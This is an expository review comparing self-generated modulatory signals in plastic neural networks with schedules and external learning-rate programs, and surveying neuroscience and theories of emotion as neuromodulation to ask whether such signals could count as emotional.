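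The control network has fixed weights and no memory. If the same pair appears in the same order with the same feedback, the signal m can change only because the plastic weights have changed the main network's activity. Once m reaches zero, the plastic weights stop changing too, since nothing decays in this version, and m stays at zero until a different pair or different feedback arrives. The network therefore learns from a pair until that learning has changed its activity enough to bring m to zero, and it doesn't count the repeats.

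The simplest description of m is error-driven gating, in which m is large when the network is wrong and small when it is right. On this view, m faded because the network had learned the pair. In the minimal algorithm, m would drop to zero at the first correct answer. The published curve averages 100 episodes, so sudden drops at different times could appear as a gradual decline. If m also shrinks gradually within a single episode while all the answers are correct, it must depend on something finer than errors, perhaps how strongly the network prefers the right item.

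In psychology, habituation means that a response weakens because a stimulus keeps recurring without consequence. The response typically recovers after a rest. AutoHebb can't show that recovery, because nothing in the network changes between trials, so a pause of any length would leave m unchanged. It could still show a weaker response to a familiar pair than to a new one, even when the network answers both equally well.

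Loss of interest would have to affect more than learning. A bored animal looks away, responds more slowly or finds something else to do. AutoHebb cannot skip a trial or switch to another pair, and m affects only the plastic weights. To test for anything like interest, researchers would have to let the network choose what it sees next and let m influence that choice. A positive result would still be about behaviour, whereas interest in the ordinary sense is also felt. Recordings of m cannot show whether the network feels anything, because the same chain from feedback to activity to weights would explain the fall in m either way.

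Error-driven gating is the best description for now because it requires the fewest assumptions and matches the minimal algorithm. The repeated trials can't rule out habituation, though, because D and E became familiar and well learned at the same time. Random feedback would separate the two explanations if the network kept seeing D and E but half of its answers were marked wrong, whatever it chose. If errors drive m, it should keep returning after each "wrong" answer, even on the hundredth trial, whereas under habituation it should still fade.

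## Comparisons with schedules and externally set parameters

A signal that grows after errors could come from a few lines of ordinary code instead of a neuron. The code would count a network's mistakes and raise its learning rate as they accumulate. To find out what a network gains by computing the signal itself, we therefore need to compare it with this kind of code as well as with a preset schedule.

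### Four kinds of control

Each kind of control is a different way of setting M, the number that multiplies the change in a plastic weight at time t.

| Control | Formula | What M depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | M(t) = c | Nothing |
| Schedule | M(t) = f(t) | Time |
| Outside program | M(t) = g(recent results) | Performance statistics, such as the share of recent choices that failed |
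| Network's own signal | M(t) = h(activity at time t) | The state of the network |

Gradient descent can tune c, f and g, just as it tunes the weights that make up h. A common external program lowers the learning rate when the error has stopped falling for a while.

According to *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved plastic networks, evolution has to find which signals trigger modulation and which neurons it targets before a network can modulate itself. When an outside program modulates the network instead, its programmer specifies both.

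### A reward that moves without warning

Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left is rewarded for the first 20 trials, except on trial 10, when right is rewarded by chance. From trial 21 on, right is always rewarded. No input signals either change in advance, but after each trial the network receives feedback on which side was rewarded.

A single plastic weight, w, holds the network's estimate of how likely left is to pay. It starts at 0.5, and the network goes left unless w is below 0.5. After each trial, w changes by this rule:

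new w = w + M × (outcome − w)

The outcome is 1 if the left side was rewarded and 0 if the right side was. Unlike a Hebbian rule, this rule already sets the direction of learning, so M controls only its speed. Keeping M at 1, the full learning speed, would be a mistake because the network would switch sides after every stray result.

Suppose the constant rate is 0.1 and the schedule is 1/t. The outside program sets M to 0.5 when at least two of the last three choices have failed, and to 0.1 otherwise. In the self-modulating network, a neuron receives the latest failure and a trace of the one before. It outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0.1 otherwise.

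| Control | w after trial 20 | Wrong choices after the reward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.90 | 6 |
| Schedule | 0.95 | 19 |
| Outside program | 0.90 | 2 |
| Network's own signal | 0.90 | 2 |

With the constant rate, w loses a tenth of its value in each trial and drops below 0.5 after the sixth. Under the schedule, w is the average of all outcomes so far. Left has been rewarded 19 times by trial 20, so right must also be rewarded 19 times before the average can fall below 0.5. Neither the program nor the neuron responds to the first failure, just as neither responded to the stray result at trial 10. The second failure raises M to 0.5, which lowers w from 0.81 to 0.41.

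The program does as well as the neuron, so moving the computation inside the network has no benefit here. Doing so could help if the network had information that the program lacked. For example, if a light usually came on just before the reward moved, training could make the modulatory neuron respond to the light, but a program that only counts failures would not respond to it. A programmer could add the light to the program's inputs, but would first have to know that it predicts the move.

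### Replaying the signal

In this example, the network's M is 0.1 on every trial except trial 22, when it is 0.5. A list of those values is a schedule. Any recorded signal has the same effect when it is supplied from outside to an identical network facing the same trials, so a network given this schedule also makes two wrong choices after the reward moves.

The two networks behave differently if the reward moves at trial 31 instead. In the network that generates its own signal, the signal rises at trial 32, and the network still makes only two wrong choices. The replayed signal rises at trial 22, when nothing has happened, and stays at 0.1 when the reward moves. That network makes seven wrong choices, the same number as with a constant rate. The replay can even do harm if a stray result falls on trial 22, because the result takes w from 0.91 to 0.46 and the network leaves the side that is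 still rewarded.

Calling M self-generated therefore means that it would have been different if events had left the network in a different state. A recording of one run can't show this, because it contains only the values M took. Researchers have to change the events and see whether M changes too. If it doesn't, the signal is in practice a schedule, even if a neuron computes it. The step-3 signal in Miconi and Kay's ranking networks comes close to being such a schedule.

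It also matters less than it might seem whether the computation happens inside the network. An external program that read every neuron's activity and applied the same function h would always produce the same M. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier with a controller that reads the current image and a running record of each neuron's past activity, then returns four numbers for every neuron. Two of them mix the neuron's current weights with a slow-moving average of its earlier ones, and the other two alter its response. Gradient descent trains the controller and the classifier together. We could call the controller part of the network or a device attached to it without changing its output.

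### Delays and replays in experiments

Miconi and colleagues built random delays into the cue task of *Backpropamine*, so some learning schedules can't reliably coincide with rewards. A burst of learning fixed at step 40 might coincide with a reward in one episode and an empty step in the next. The trained networks' signals did respond to reward, though one network tended to produce a negative M after a positive reward, while another tended to do the opposite.

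The delays don't rule out a slower schedule. One of the network's inputs is the time since the episode began, so the modulatory neuron could have learned to keep M large early, when the target is still unknown, and reduce it later. The plain plastic networks, which failed at this task with a constant rate, might have done better with one that fell during the episode. To find out, researchers could train networks with a separate rate for each of the 200 time steps, set by gradient descent. They could also replay M from one episode in another episode of the same network, which would preserve the signal's average and variability but break its link to events.

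Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026) ran a replay test of this sort in *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, although their signal controlled how strongly neurons responded, not how much their connections changed. They used a chip with electronic neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Sixty of these neurons, with fixed random connections, received recordings of people saying "five" or "nine". Every 40 milliseconds, a small neural network on a separate computer read the input and the chip's activity, then adjusted the strength of the excitatory and inhibitory signals reaching the 48 excitatory neurons. Two trained output units, also off the chip, identified the digit.

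| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No modulation | 71.4% |
| No modulation, output units trained further | 83.9% |
| Modulation | 88.6% |
| Trained with modulation, then tested with another recording's settings | about 75% |
| Trained with modulation, then tested with constant average settings | about 70% |

Replaying the settings from another recording lowered accuracy by 14.1 points, and holding them at their average lowered it by 18.8, so the trained system evidently relied on settings that matched its input. But its output units had been trained with matching settings and had no chance to adjust when these were removed. After further training without modulation, the output units came within 4.7 points of the modulated system, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The replay test therefore shows that a system can come to depend on its own signal, but not that a system trained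 with constant settings from the start would be much worse.

The evidence for the drop under replay is also borderline. Mehta and colleagues tested only five networks, and the p-value was 0.051. None of their comparisons was significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.

*Neuronal Response Clamp* (2010) reported a similar result in living neurons. A controller monitored a neuron's responses to stimulation and adjusted the stimulation to keep them steady. When the researchers replayed the recorded stimulation to the same neuron, its responses were less stable. A living neuron can't be returned to exactly its earlier state, so the same sequence no longer suited it.

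### Three numbers called a mood

Some systems described in terms of neuromodulators take their settings entirely from outside. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, which they also titled *Mood Swings* and presented in 2025, use three numbers to set what they call a "computational mood". They build on Kenji Doya's proposal that neuromodulators set the brain's learning parameters. One number stands for dopamine and two for serotonin. The agent plays a game like Pac-Man, collecting pellets in a maze and avoiding ghosts, and learns by these steps:

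adjusted reward = reward − risk number × danger

prediction error = adjusted reward + 0.99 × predicted value of the next position − predicted value of the current one

learning signal = dopamine number × prediction error

The danger is 1/(1 + distance to the nearest dangerous ghost). If that ghost is two squares away and the risk number is 1, a pellet worth 1 point counts as 0.67. The third number adds a bonus for varied actions. The network supplies the predicted values, but the experimenters choose all three numbers and keep them constant during each episode.

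Fumarola and Ruan tried 36 combinations and trained new networks from scratch for each.

| Setting | Average score | Fatal collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 134 | 2.1% |
| High dopamine number | 155 | 4.2% |
| High serotonin numbers | 124 | 0.7% |
| All three high | 142 | 1.8% |

In a second game, with lava and spikes, the high dopamine number raised the average score from 94 to 116 and the death rate from 4.1% to 12.3%. High serotonin numbers reduced the death rate to 1.3% and the average score to 85.

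These results show that agents trained with different constants take different risks. Fumarola and Ruan also claim that a trained agent can change its mood mid-game without any change to its weights, but their algorithm doesn't allow this. The three numbers appear only in the equations that change the weights, so they have no influence on what the agent does once learning stops. Fumarola and Ruan present a graph in which an agent becomes more cautious within tens of steps of a switch, but they describe the traces as "illustrative" in the caption.

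The effect of the dopamine number is also hard to explain. The agents learned with Adam, which divides each weight's change by a running measure of the size of its gradients. When the other two numbers are zero, this division should cancel most of the effect of multiplying every prediction error by 4.

### Scaling connections with one number

A number set from outside can change behaviour immediately if it enters the equation for a neuron's output. Tsuda, Pate and colleagues, in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, did this by multiplying connection weights. The team included the neuroscientist Kay Tye. The experimenters set the factor, which could apply to the whole network or one group of neurons:

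strength in use = factor × trained weight

With a factor of 0.5, a weight of 0.6 acts as 0.3. The trained weight stays the same, so the original behaviour returns when the factor goes back to 1. Halving every weight changes the path activity takes through the network, not just the strength of the output, because the neurons' responses are nonlinear and feed back into one another.

Tsuda and colleagues trained recurrent networks to respond to a stimulus one way at a factor of 1 and another way at 0.5. The networks learned both responses with the same weights, even when the factor was applied to only a tenth of the neurons. The researchers also got nine sets of responses from one network by applying a factor of 2.5 to one of nine separate groups of neurons at a time.

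Fruit flies respond to weaker sugar solutions the longer they have gone without food, and dopamine controls this change. Tsuda and colleagues trained networks to behave like fed flies at a factor of 1 and like flies starved for two days at a factor of 5. Intermediate factors, which were not used in training, produced intermediate behaviour. At a factor of 3, for example, the networks behaved much like flies starved for one day.

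Networks also differed in how sensitive they were to the factor, despite the same training. Across 29 networks trained at factors of 1 and 9, the factor at which the output was halfway between the two behaviours ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. The same external setting can therefore put two equally competent networks in rather different states.

The factor changes how a network uses what it has learned, whereas M changes what it learns. Tsuda and colleagues chose their factors arbitrarily and left the question of how a network might learn good ones to later work. The recurrent network in *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* generates its own modulators, which affect its connectivity and its learning. Once the network had trained on tasks with rewards, the modulator levels encoded the context and the difference between actual and expected reward.

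### Signals computed during training

Other systems use performance statistics to adjust the training of a network whose weights are fixed afterwards. In the method of Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, a separate network with eight hidden neurons reads the classification error on each batch of training images. It outputs a gate between 0 and 1, which scales an extra penalty:

total error = classification error + constant × gate × Hebbian penalty

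The penalty is "Hebbian" only in a loose sense. For each image filter in one layer, it measures the squared difference between the filter's average activity and its average weight. In a second phase of training, the gate also scales a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the first phase, and another term pulls together the network's representations of images from the same class.

Miličević and Grbić tested the method on five standard image networks and three datasets of small images. Accuracy was 2.0 to 9.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. ResNet-18, for example, improved from 66.1% to 74.9% on a dataset with 100 classes. They didn't compare the trained gate with a constant one, so the penalties and the extra term could account for the whole improvement.

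There is also reason to doubt that the gate opens when the classification error is high and closes as it falls, as Miličević and Grbić describe. Gradient descent adjusts the gate to reduce the total error. The penalties can't be negative, so closing the gate reduces the total whether the classification error is high or low. Even if the gate did follow the classification error, a schedule could probably imitate it quite closely, because that error usually falls in much the same way from one training run to the next, and ordinary training has no equivalent of a reward that moves without warning. Miličević and Grbić already used a preset schedule for the overall learning rate.

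*NeuroPlastic* puts the modulation in the optimizer, the program that applies gradient descent's changes to the weights. The optimizer multiplies each weight's change by its own factor:

factor = 0.4 × activity + 0.4 × current gradient + 0.2 × memory

"Activity" is a running average of the size of the weight's gradient, not a measure of neurons firing. "Memory" is larger when recent gradients have pointed consistently in one direction. The optimizer divides each quantity by its average over many weights, so a typical weight has a factor of about 1. If a weight's current gradient is twice the average and the other two quantities are typical, the factor is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.4. In the tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the optimizer limited the factor to between 0.9 and 1.1, so this weight's factor would be 1.1.

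The researchers compared the full NeuroPlastic optimizer with a version that used only the current gradient. The full version was more accurate by about 0.1 percentage points on images of digits and 0.6 on images of clothing, averaged over three runs. With the same settings on a harder set of colour photographs, it was about 0.1 points less accurate. In a separate comparison on those photographs, well-tuned standard optimizers also did better than NeuroPlastic.

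The simpler version also varies its factor from one update to the next, so the tests on digits and clothing measure what the two added statistics contribute. They don't test whether a varying factor beats a constant one. The researchers also tried several other ways of using the statistics on the photographs. Most did worse than standard optimizers, but one that adjusted the learning rate based on the statistics came close to well-tuned ordinary gradient descent.

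## Evidence from brains and theories of emotion as neuromodulation

Neuromodulators, the chemicals that modulatory signals are named after, are active when an animal is afraid, stressed or expecting a reward, and they change how it learns. Several researchers have proposed that adjusting how a brain learns and acts is a large part of what emotion does. If they are right, even a simple network that adjusts its own learning has something in common with a frightened or excited animal.

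### Doya's four assignments

Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, noted that robots could learn many tasks, but only after a human expert had tuned their hyperparameters, usually by trial and error, while even primitive animals adapt to new surroundings without an expert. He inferred that brains can tune their own hyperparameters, an ability he called metalearning, and suggested that neuromodulators do the tuning.

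He set out the idea in the equations of reinforcement learning. Each situation has a value, which is the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the animal compares the outcome with that expectation and corrects the value:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

corrected value = old value + α × prediction error

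The same error also measures the merit of an action, and actions with more merit are more likely:

chance of an action = e^(β × its merit) / sum of e^(β × merit) over all actions

| Chemical | What it encodes or controls | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | The old situation gains more value |
| Serotonin | γ, the time scale of evaluation | Distant rewards count for more |
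| Noradrenaline | β, the inverse temperature | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | α, the learning rate | Each experience changes the values more |

Suppose a rat is in a passage with a value of 0.5. A step forward brings no food but leads to a junction with a value of 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and with α at 0.1 the value of the passage rises to 0.522. If γ is 0.5, the error is −0.1 and the value falls to 0.49. If stepping forward has a merit of 0.22 and the rat's only alternative has a merit of 0, the rat steps forward about 55% of the time when β is 1 and 90% when β is 10.

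Of the three settings, only α directly gates plasticity. γ affects learning through the prediction error, and β affects it through which experiences the rat has. The prediction error also multiplies the change in value, but it determines what is learned, while α scales how much is learned from a given error. In a three-factor rule, M can combine the prediction error and α in one number. M therefore covers at most two of Doya's four quantities and leaves out patience (γ) and randomness of choice (β).

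Neuroscientists at the time mostly studied emotion as a set of emergency programs, such as fleeing and freezing. Doya thought emotion's effect on learning was just as worth studying, and he attributed many psychiatric disorders to learning systems that had run out of control. He therefore suggested treating emotion as the metalearning system itself. His two-page proposal was a research strategy rather than a finding, and it did not specify which combination of settings would make up fear or joy.

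The dopamine assignment has held up best. According to the OIST chapter on meta-learning, recordings have shown that dopamine cells represent the prediction error. The evidence on serotonin is mixed. Serotonin cells in rats fire more while the animals wait for food, and stimulating such cells encourages waiting, as a higher γ should. But these cells also seem to help animals switch choices when rewards move. Grossman and colleagues suggested in 2021 that they help set the learning rate, a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

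Noradrenaline's role is even less clear. Short bursts from noradrenaline cells may help an animal pick its best option, while steady activity may lead it to try others, so noradrenaline could make choices either less or more random. The chapter also describes a rival theory by Yu and Dayan, which links acetylcholine to expected uncertainty, as with a lever known to give a reward seven times in ten. It links noradrenaline to unexpected uncertainty, as when the lever suddenly stops giving rewards.

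Mei and colleagues, who last revised their review in March 2026, describe the interplay between neuromodulators as more complex than researchers had expected. In their demonstration, an artificial network combines a reward mechanism modelled on dopamine with a flexibility mechanism modelled on noradrenaline, in a task that requires responding to some cues and ignoring others. Doya's general idea is compatible with this complexity, because it requires only that neuromodulators jointly control settings of this kind. The complexity is a bigger problem for Fumarola and Ruan, who represent a mood with three numbers.

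### Emotions as chemical patterns

Fellous (2004), in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, arrived at a related view by studying emotion instead of learning. He began by noting that researchers had failed to find an emotion centre in the brain. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, is important in fear, but other regions take part too. All of these regions have functions unrelated to emotion, so surgeons could not remove fear without affecting something else.

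Fellous therefore looked for emotion in the chemical state of brain regions. Each neuron has its own mix of receptors for neuromodulators, and at any moment some of these receptors are active. In his account, an emotion is a changing pattern of receptor activity across the brain, while cognition consists of the signals the same neurons exchange. Emotion and cognition affect each other because neuromodulators alter how neurons respond, and many neurons influence the cells that release neuromodulators.

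The brain tends to settle into the more stable of these patterns, which Fellous identifies with familiar emotions such as fear. The theory explains why emotions can outlast their causes, since neuromodulators act over anything from milliseconds to hours. It also explains why a drug such as Prozac, which acts on serotonin, can change mood directly. Fellous accounts for rage in a traffic jam by suggesting that an event might occasionally push the brain into a pattern that neither evolution nor learning had linked to that event.

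He comes closest to describing a modulatory signal when he argues that a main function of emotion is to communicate "simplified but high impact information". A scream carries no details about the danger, but it changes what everyone nearby is doing. Likewise, a release of noradrenaline throughout the cortex carries no information about its cause, but it changes how easily many neurons respond. M is just as compact and can alter thousands of connections at once.

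Fellous concludes that frogs have frog-emotions and that robots could have robot-emotions, at least in function, just as a patient with an artificial heart can truthfully claim to have a heart. He treats feelings as a separate problem. The comparison works only if we know what emotions do as well as we know what hearts do. Engineers can check whether an artificial heart pumps blood, but Fellous leaves open how many of the proposed functions of emotion a robot would need, and one theorist he cites lists ten.

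Fellous suggests building robot emotions as system-wide control over the settings of many parallel processes, with each process able to influence that control. He rules out a separate module that calculates an emotional value. Backpropamine partly matches his suggestion, because the neurons that M affects also help to produce M. But he also wants emotions to interact with one another and to rise and fade at their own pace, and backpropamine has no mechanism designed for either.

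A brain is always in some pattern of neuromodulation, so Fellous accepts that it is always in some emotional state. He calls it an open question whether any set of neuromodulations characterizes all emotions. Without an answer, we can't use his theory to separate emotional modulation from other kinds, in a brain or in an artificial network.

### Emotions as criteria for choosing activities

Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, proposes a different role for emotion, which is to guide the choice of what to do next. An agent can't work out which goals will serve it best over a lifetime, because predicting further ahead quickly becomes too hard for any amount of computing power. Reasoning can analyse the options, but the agent also needs a way to value them, and Gros argues that emotions provide it. Gros also argues that emotions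 are abstract because the same ones apply to very different activities, as when a violinist is frustrated by a bad performance and a driver by a speeding ticket.

He illustrates the idea with a program that chooses which game to play. After each game, the program classifies it by fixed criteria. For example, a game might count as boring if the estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout, and as challenging if that chance fell very low at some point. The program also has a "character", a preferred mix of experiences, and it chooses games so that its actual mix comes as close as possible. Suppose its record looks like this:

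| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chess | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Preferred mix | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The program aims to be bored a fifth of the time, rather than satisfied as often as possible. If it plays each game half of the time, its experience matches its character exactly. If a run of weak opponents then makes half of its recent games boring, its boredom is 30 percentage points above the target, and it can correct this by playing more Go.

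Gros offers this as a minimal illustration and does not claim that it matches particular brain processes. He says that detailed tests have yet to be developed. He expects such emotions to work like human ones, but not necessarily to feel like them.

The signal in *AutoHebb* has a little of this abstraction, because a wrong answer can increase its size regardless of which items were involved. But it doesn't determine what the agent does next, as the evaluation does in Gros's program. Doya, Fellous and Gros all describe emotion as a compact signal with wide effects, but they describe different effects. For Doya the signal tunes learning and choice, for Fellous it changes how neurons respond, and for Gros it selects activities. The M of a plastic network does only part of what Doya describes.

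### Dopamine and recent activity

The best evidence that brains use something like a three-factor rule comes from slices of mouse brain. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, Yagishita and colleagues (2014) tested whether dopamine could strengthen connections that had been active a moment earlier. They studied the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward, and measured the size of spines, the tiny bulges on a neuron where it receives input. Larger spines generally go with stronger connections.

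Yagishita's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, describes the procedure. For the presynaptic factor, a laser released a pulse of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, at a single spine. The postsynaptic factor was three spikes in the receiving neuron immediately afterwards. This pairing occurred ten times in one second. For the third factor, ten flashes of blue light over 0.3 seconds made genetically altered fibres release dopamine. The whole sequence ran 15 times at ten-second intervals, with the light starting between 1 second before and 5 seconds after the pairings began.

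The spines grew most when the light started 0.6 seconds after the pairings began. Dopamine that came a second too early or five seconds late had no clear effect. The published paper gives the effective window as 0.3 to 2 seconds. In the thesis, only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second differed significantly from pairings without dopamine, so the edges of the window are less certain than its centre.

Gerstner and colleagues point out that the delays run from the start of the one-second stimulation, so a delay of 1 second means that dopamine came straight after the activity. At the best delay, the flashes came during the pairings. The window closes about a second after the activity ends, which is short compared with the delays that many animals have to learn across.

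The thesis also explains how a cell can detect the order of events. Spikes prime an enzyme inside the receiving neuron. If dopamine arrives soon afterwards, the primed enzyme produces enough cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule, to start a chain of reactions that lets the spine grow. In the neuron's thin outer branches, another enzyme quickly destroys cyclic AMP, so dopamine without recent spikes has little effect there. The early steps of this chain also took place in neighbouring spines, but only the spine that had received glutamate grew, so a widespread chemical signal can change one connection without changing those beside it.

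### Noradrenaline and emotional memory

Dopamine's effect on spines shows how a chemical can gate learning, but not that it does so during emotion. Research on noradrenaline is more relevant because it concerns a familiar effect of emotion, our tendency to remember upsetting events. Researchers in Japan saw this tendency even in 51 people with Alzheimer's disease who had lived through the Kobe earthquake. Six to ten weeks later, 86% of them remembered the earthquake, but only 31% remembered a brain scan they had after it.

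*Involvement of the amygdala in memory storage* (McGaugh, Cahill and Roozendaal, 1996) reviews experiments in which drugs that activate noradrenaline's beta receptors improved rats' memory when infused into the amygdala after training. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *‘Significance and Remembrance’ Revisited*, infusing noradrenaline itself had the same effect, and adding propranolol, which blocks beta receptors, prevented it. Because the infusions came after training, they must have affected how the brain stored the experience rather than how attentive the rats were during it.

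Larry Cahill, James McGaugh and colleagues tested the idea on people in 1994. Volunteers took 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo, and an hour later watched slides that told a neutral or an upsetting story. In the upsetting version, a car nearly kills a boy and surgeons reattach his feet. In a surprise test a week later, those who had taken propranolol remembered less of the upsetting part, but the drug did not affect memory of the neutral story.

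A later attempt did not reproduce this. O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, in *Memory for emotional material*, gave 36 adults a placebo, the same dose of propranolol, or nadolol, a beta blocker that doesn't enter the brain. The team included Cahill and used the same slides with the upsetting story. Both drugs lowered blood pressure, but neither affected memory. All three groups remembered the upsetting part best.

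The same researchers then tested the effects of both blocking and stimulating noradrenaline activity. In *Stimulation of the noradrenergic system enhances and blockade reduces memory*, O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues (1999) gave another 36 adults metoprolol (a different beta blocker), a placebo, or yohimbine, which stimulates noradrenaline activity. The table shows the averages for each group of 12.

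| Measure | Metoprolol | Placebo | Yohimbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate during the slides | 53.8 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Emotional reaction, from 0 to 10 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Opening slides recalled, out of 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Upsetting slides recalled, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Closing slides recalled, out of 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Total recall was lowest with metoprolol, higher with placebo and highest with yohimbine, as the researchers had predicted (p < 0.01). When they analysed the parts of the story separately, the trend reached borderline significance only for the upsetting slides (p = 0.05). I am less sure the effect was specific to emotion. Compared with placebo, metoprolol lowered recall by 0.8 slides in the upsetting part and by 0.7 in the fairly neutral opening, and nobody saw a neutral version of the whole story. Yohimbine also acts on more than noradrenaline.

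O'Carroll and colleagues suggest that propranolol failed earlier because the effect depends mainly on one type of beta receptor, which metoprolol targets more selectively. This can't be the full explanation, since propranolol blocks that receptor too.

The emotional ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, although a study with 12 people per group could easily miss a modest difference. If the result holds, noradrenaline can change how well people remember an emotional event without much change in how emotional they find it. Emotional reaction and the modulation of memory would then be related but separable.

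Later pooled analyses suggest that propranolol does somewhat reduce the memory advantage of emotional material. But in most of these experiments people took the drug before the story, so it may have affected what they noticed as well as what they stored. In mice, *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* found that the drug's effect on memory did not depend on how aversive the task was.

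There is less evidence that propranolol can weaken an old memory if a patient takes it around the time of recalling the event. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) found in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* that the drug only temporarily affected people's expression of a learned fear. Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022) corrected an earlier pooled analysis in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo* and found no effect on traumatic memories. The case for noradrenaline in emotional memory therefore rests mainly on the animal experiments and on studies of drugs given around the time of the original event.

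### The same chemicals in other work

Dopamine's effect varies between types of neuron, and even within a single cell. The timing rule in the mouse slices applied to the thin outer branches. Near the cell body, dopamine started the early reactions even without recent spikes. The rule also came from neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor. Neighbouring neurons with the D2 type respond instead to a brief dip in dopamine, which allows their spines to grow.

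In other experiments, dopamine changed the conditions for learning or its direction. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen studied connections that normally strengthen when the presynaptic cell fires just before the postsynaptic one. When dopamine could act, these connections also strengthened if the postsynaptic cell fired 10 milliseconds too early. *Chronic and Acute Manipulation of Cortical Glutamate Transmission* describes a study by Shen and colleagues of tissue from the striatum, the larger region that includes the accumbens. They found that dopamine determined whether a connection grew stronger or weaker, but that connections could sometimes change without it.

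Dopamine cells also differ in what they signal. In mice, those that project to the rear of the striatum respond more to threats and novelty than to reward. Prediction error is only one candidate for what drives this kind of learning. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent paper on reinforcement in teaching, treats the window in the accumbens as a candidate mechanism and lists several rival accounts. In one, the learner works backwards from a reward to its likely cause.

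Many of these effects have no obvious link to emotion. Dopamine is essential for movement, and people with Parkinson's disease have trouble moving because they lose the cells that make it. *Spine Enlargement of Pyramidal Tract-Type Neurons in the Motor Cortex* reports dopamine-related plasticity alongside a movement disorder. In rats without these cells, long treatment with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, enlarged spines in the motor cortex as involuntary movements appeared. Neither the cell loss nor the drug enlarged the spines on its own. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine help keep the brain awake and direct attention, so their levels change when a calm animal wakes up or hears an unfamiliar sound.

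Modulation therefore doesn't imply emotion, even in a brain. The clearest example is the mouse slices, which were 0.28 millimetres thick and had no body, behaviour or reward. Dopamine released by a light still determined which spines grew. In a living mouse, the same process may be part of an excited response to finding food, which also includes a faster heartbeat, a shift of attention and a change in what the mouse does next. An artificial network in which M just multiplies weight changes reproduces only the part of dopamine's effect that also occurs in the slices.

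## Arguments over whether the signal is emotional

A modulated network lacks most of what happens in a frightened animal, but it may still have more in common with one than a network on a schedule does. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Emotional modulation arises within the animal, responds to what matters to it and changes its processing widely.
2. A self-generated signal arises within the network, responds to what matters to it and changes its processing widely.
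3. A schedule has none of these features.

If all three are true, a self-generated signal is closer to emotional modulation than a schedule is. That would not make the signal emotional, because it could still be very different from emotional modulation.

### Testing the premises

The description of animals fits typical emotions, but it also fits hunger and pain, which arise within the animal, respond to what matters and change much of what it does. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, point out that hunger and pain, like emotions, are pleasant or unpleasant and motivate behaviour, which makes it hard to tell them apart from emotions by how they feel. A system could therefore have all three features without having anything emotional.

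Some emotional changes also start outside the animal, as when Prozac lifts a depressed person's mood. One could reply that the drug changes the chemistry inside the brain, so the modulation is still internal. But the same argument would apply to a number that an experimenter sets inside a network.

Someone making this argument could also choose the features to suit the conclusion. Cañamero (2019), in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, warns against defining emotion by a list of properties and then calling whatever has those properties an emotion. The three features in the argument are things that modulatory signals do well, and starting with facial expressions or a racing heart would lead to a different conclusion. Cañamero suggests drawing the criteria from several disciplines instead of a single theory.

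The weakest part of the premise about networks is the idea that things matter to the network. In the cue task of *Backpropamine*, a network that earned −1 on every trial would keep running until the end of the episode, just like one that earned 1, whereas an animal that keeps failing to find food starves. M also improved the performance of the word-prediction networks, which received no reward.

Some simulated agents do have something at stake. In *Cost minimisation and Reward maximisation*, Parussel and Smith simulated an agent that died if its store of energy or water ran out. Each of its ten actions raised, lowered or did not change one of the stores. In one version, neurons that received signals about the two stores released a "hunger" or a "thirst" modulator. Each modulator changed the sensitivity or the chance of firing of every neuron with the right receptors, and faded over time.

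Parussel and Smith used an evolutionary search to tune agents with and without modulators over lifetimes of 1,000 turns. The agents without modulators did slightly better on average. Parussel and Smith then ran typical agents of each kind for 10,000 turns. Activity in the unmodulated networks slowly died away, and they kept choosing the same action, while the modulated ones kept switching between the best action for energy and the best one for water. Parussel and Smith suggest that one function of emotion may be to agitate an agent so that it doesn't settle down for too long. The result comes from only one tuned design of each kind. Most people would also call hunger and thirst drives rather than emotions. But "what matters" has a clear meaning in these agents that it lacks in a network that only predicts words.

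"Changes its processing widely" can also mean either that a signal has a wide scope or that it affects many kinds of processing, such as learning, attention, memory and movement. However wide its scope, M acts directly on only one process, the change in plastic weights, while fear acts on nearly all of these kinds of processing.

The premise about schedules is false as stated, because a learning-rate schedule usually applies to every weight in the network. M had a narrower scope in the word-prediction networks, where each layer had its own M. A schedule does lack the other two features, since it is set from outside the network and doesn't respond to events. But an outside program that adjusts learning after a run of errors also responds to events, and a replayed signal has the same effect as the original until events change.

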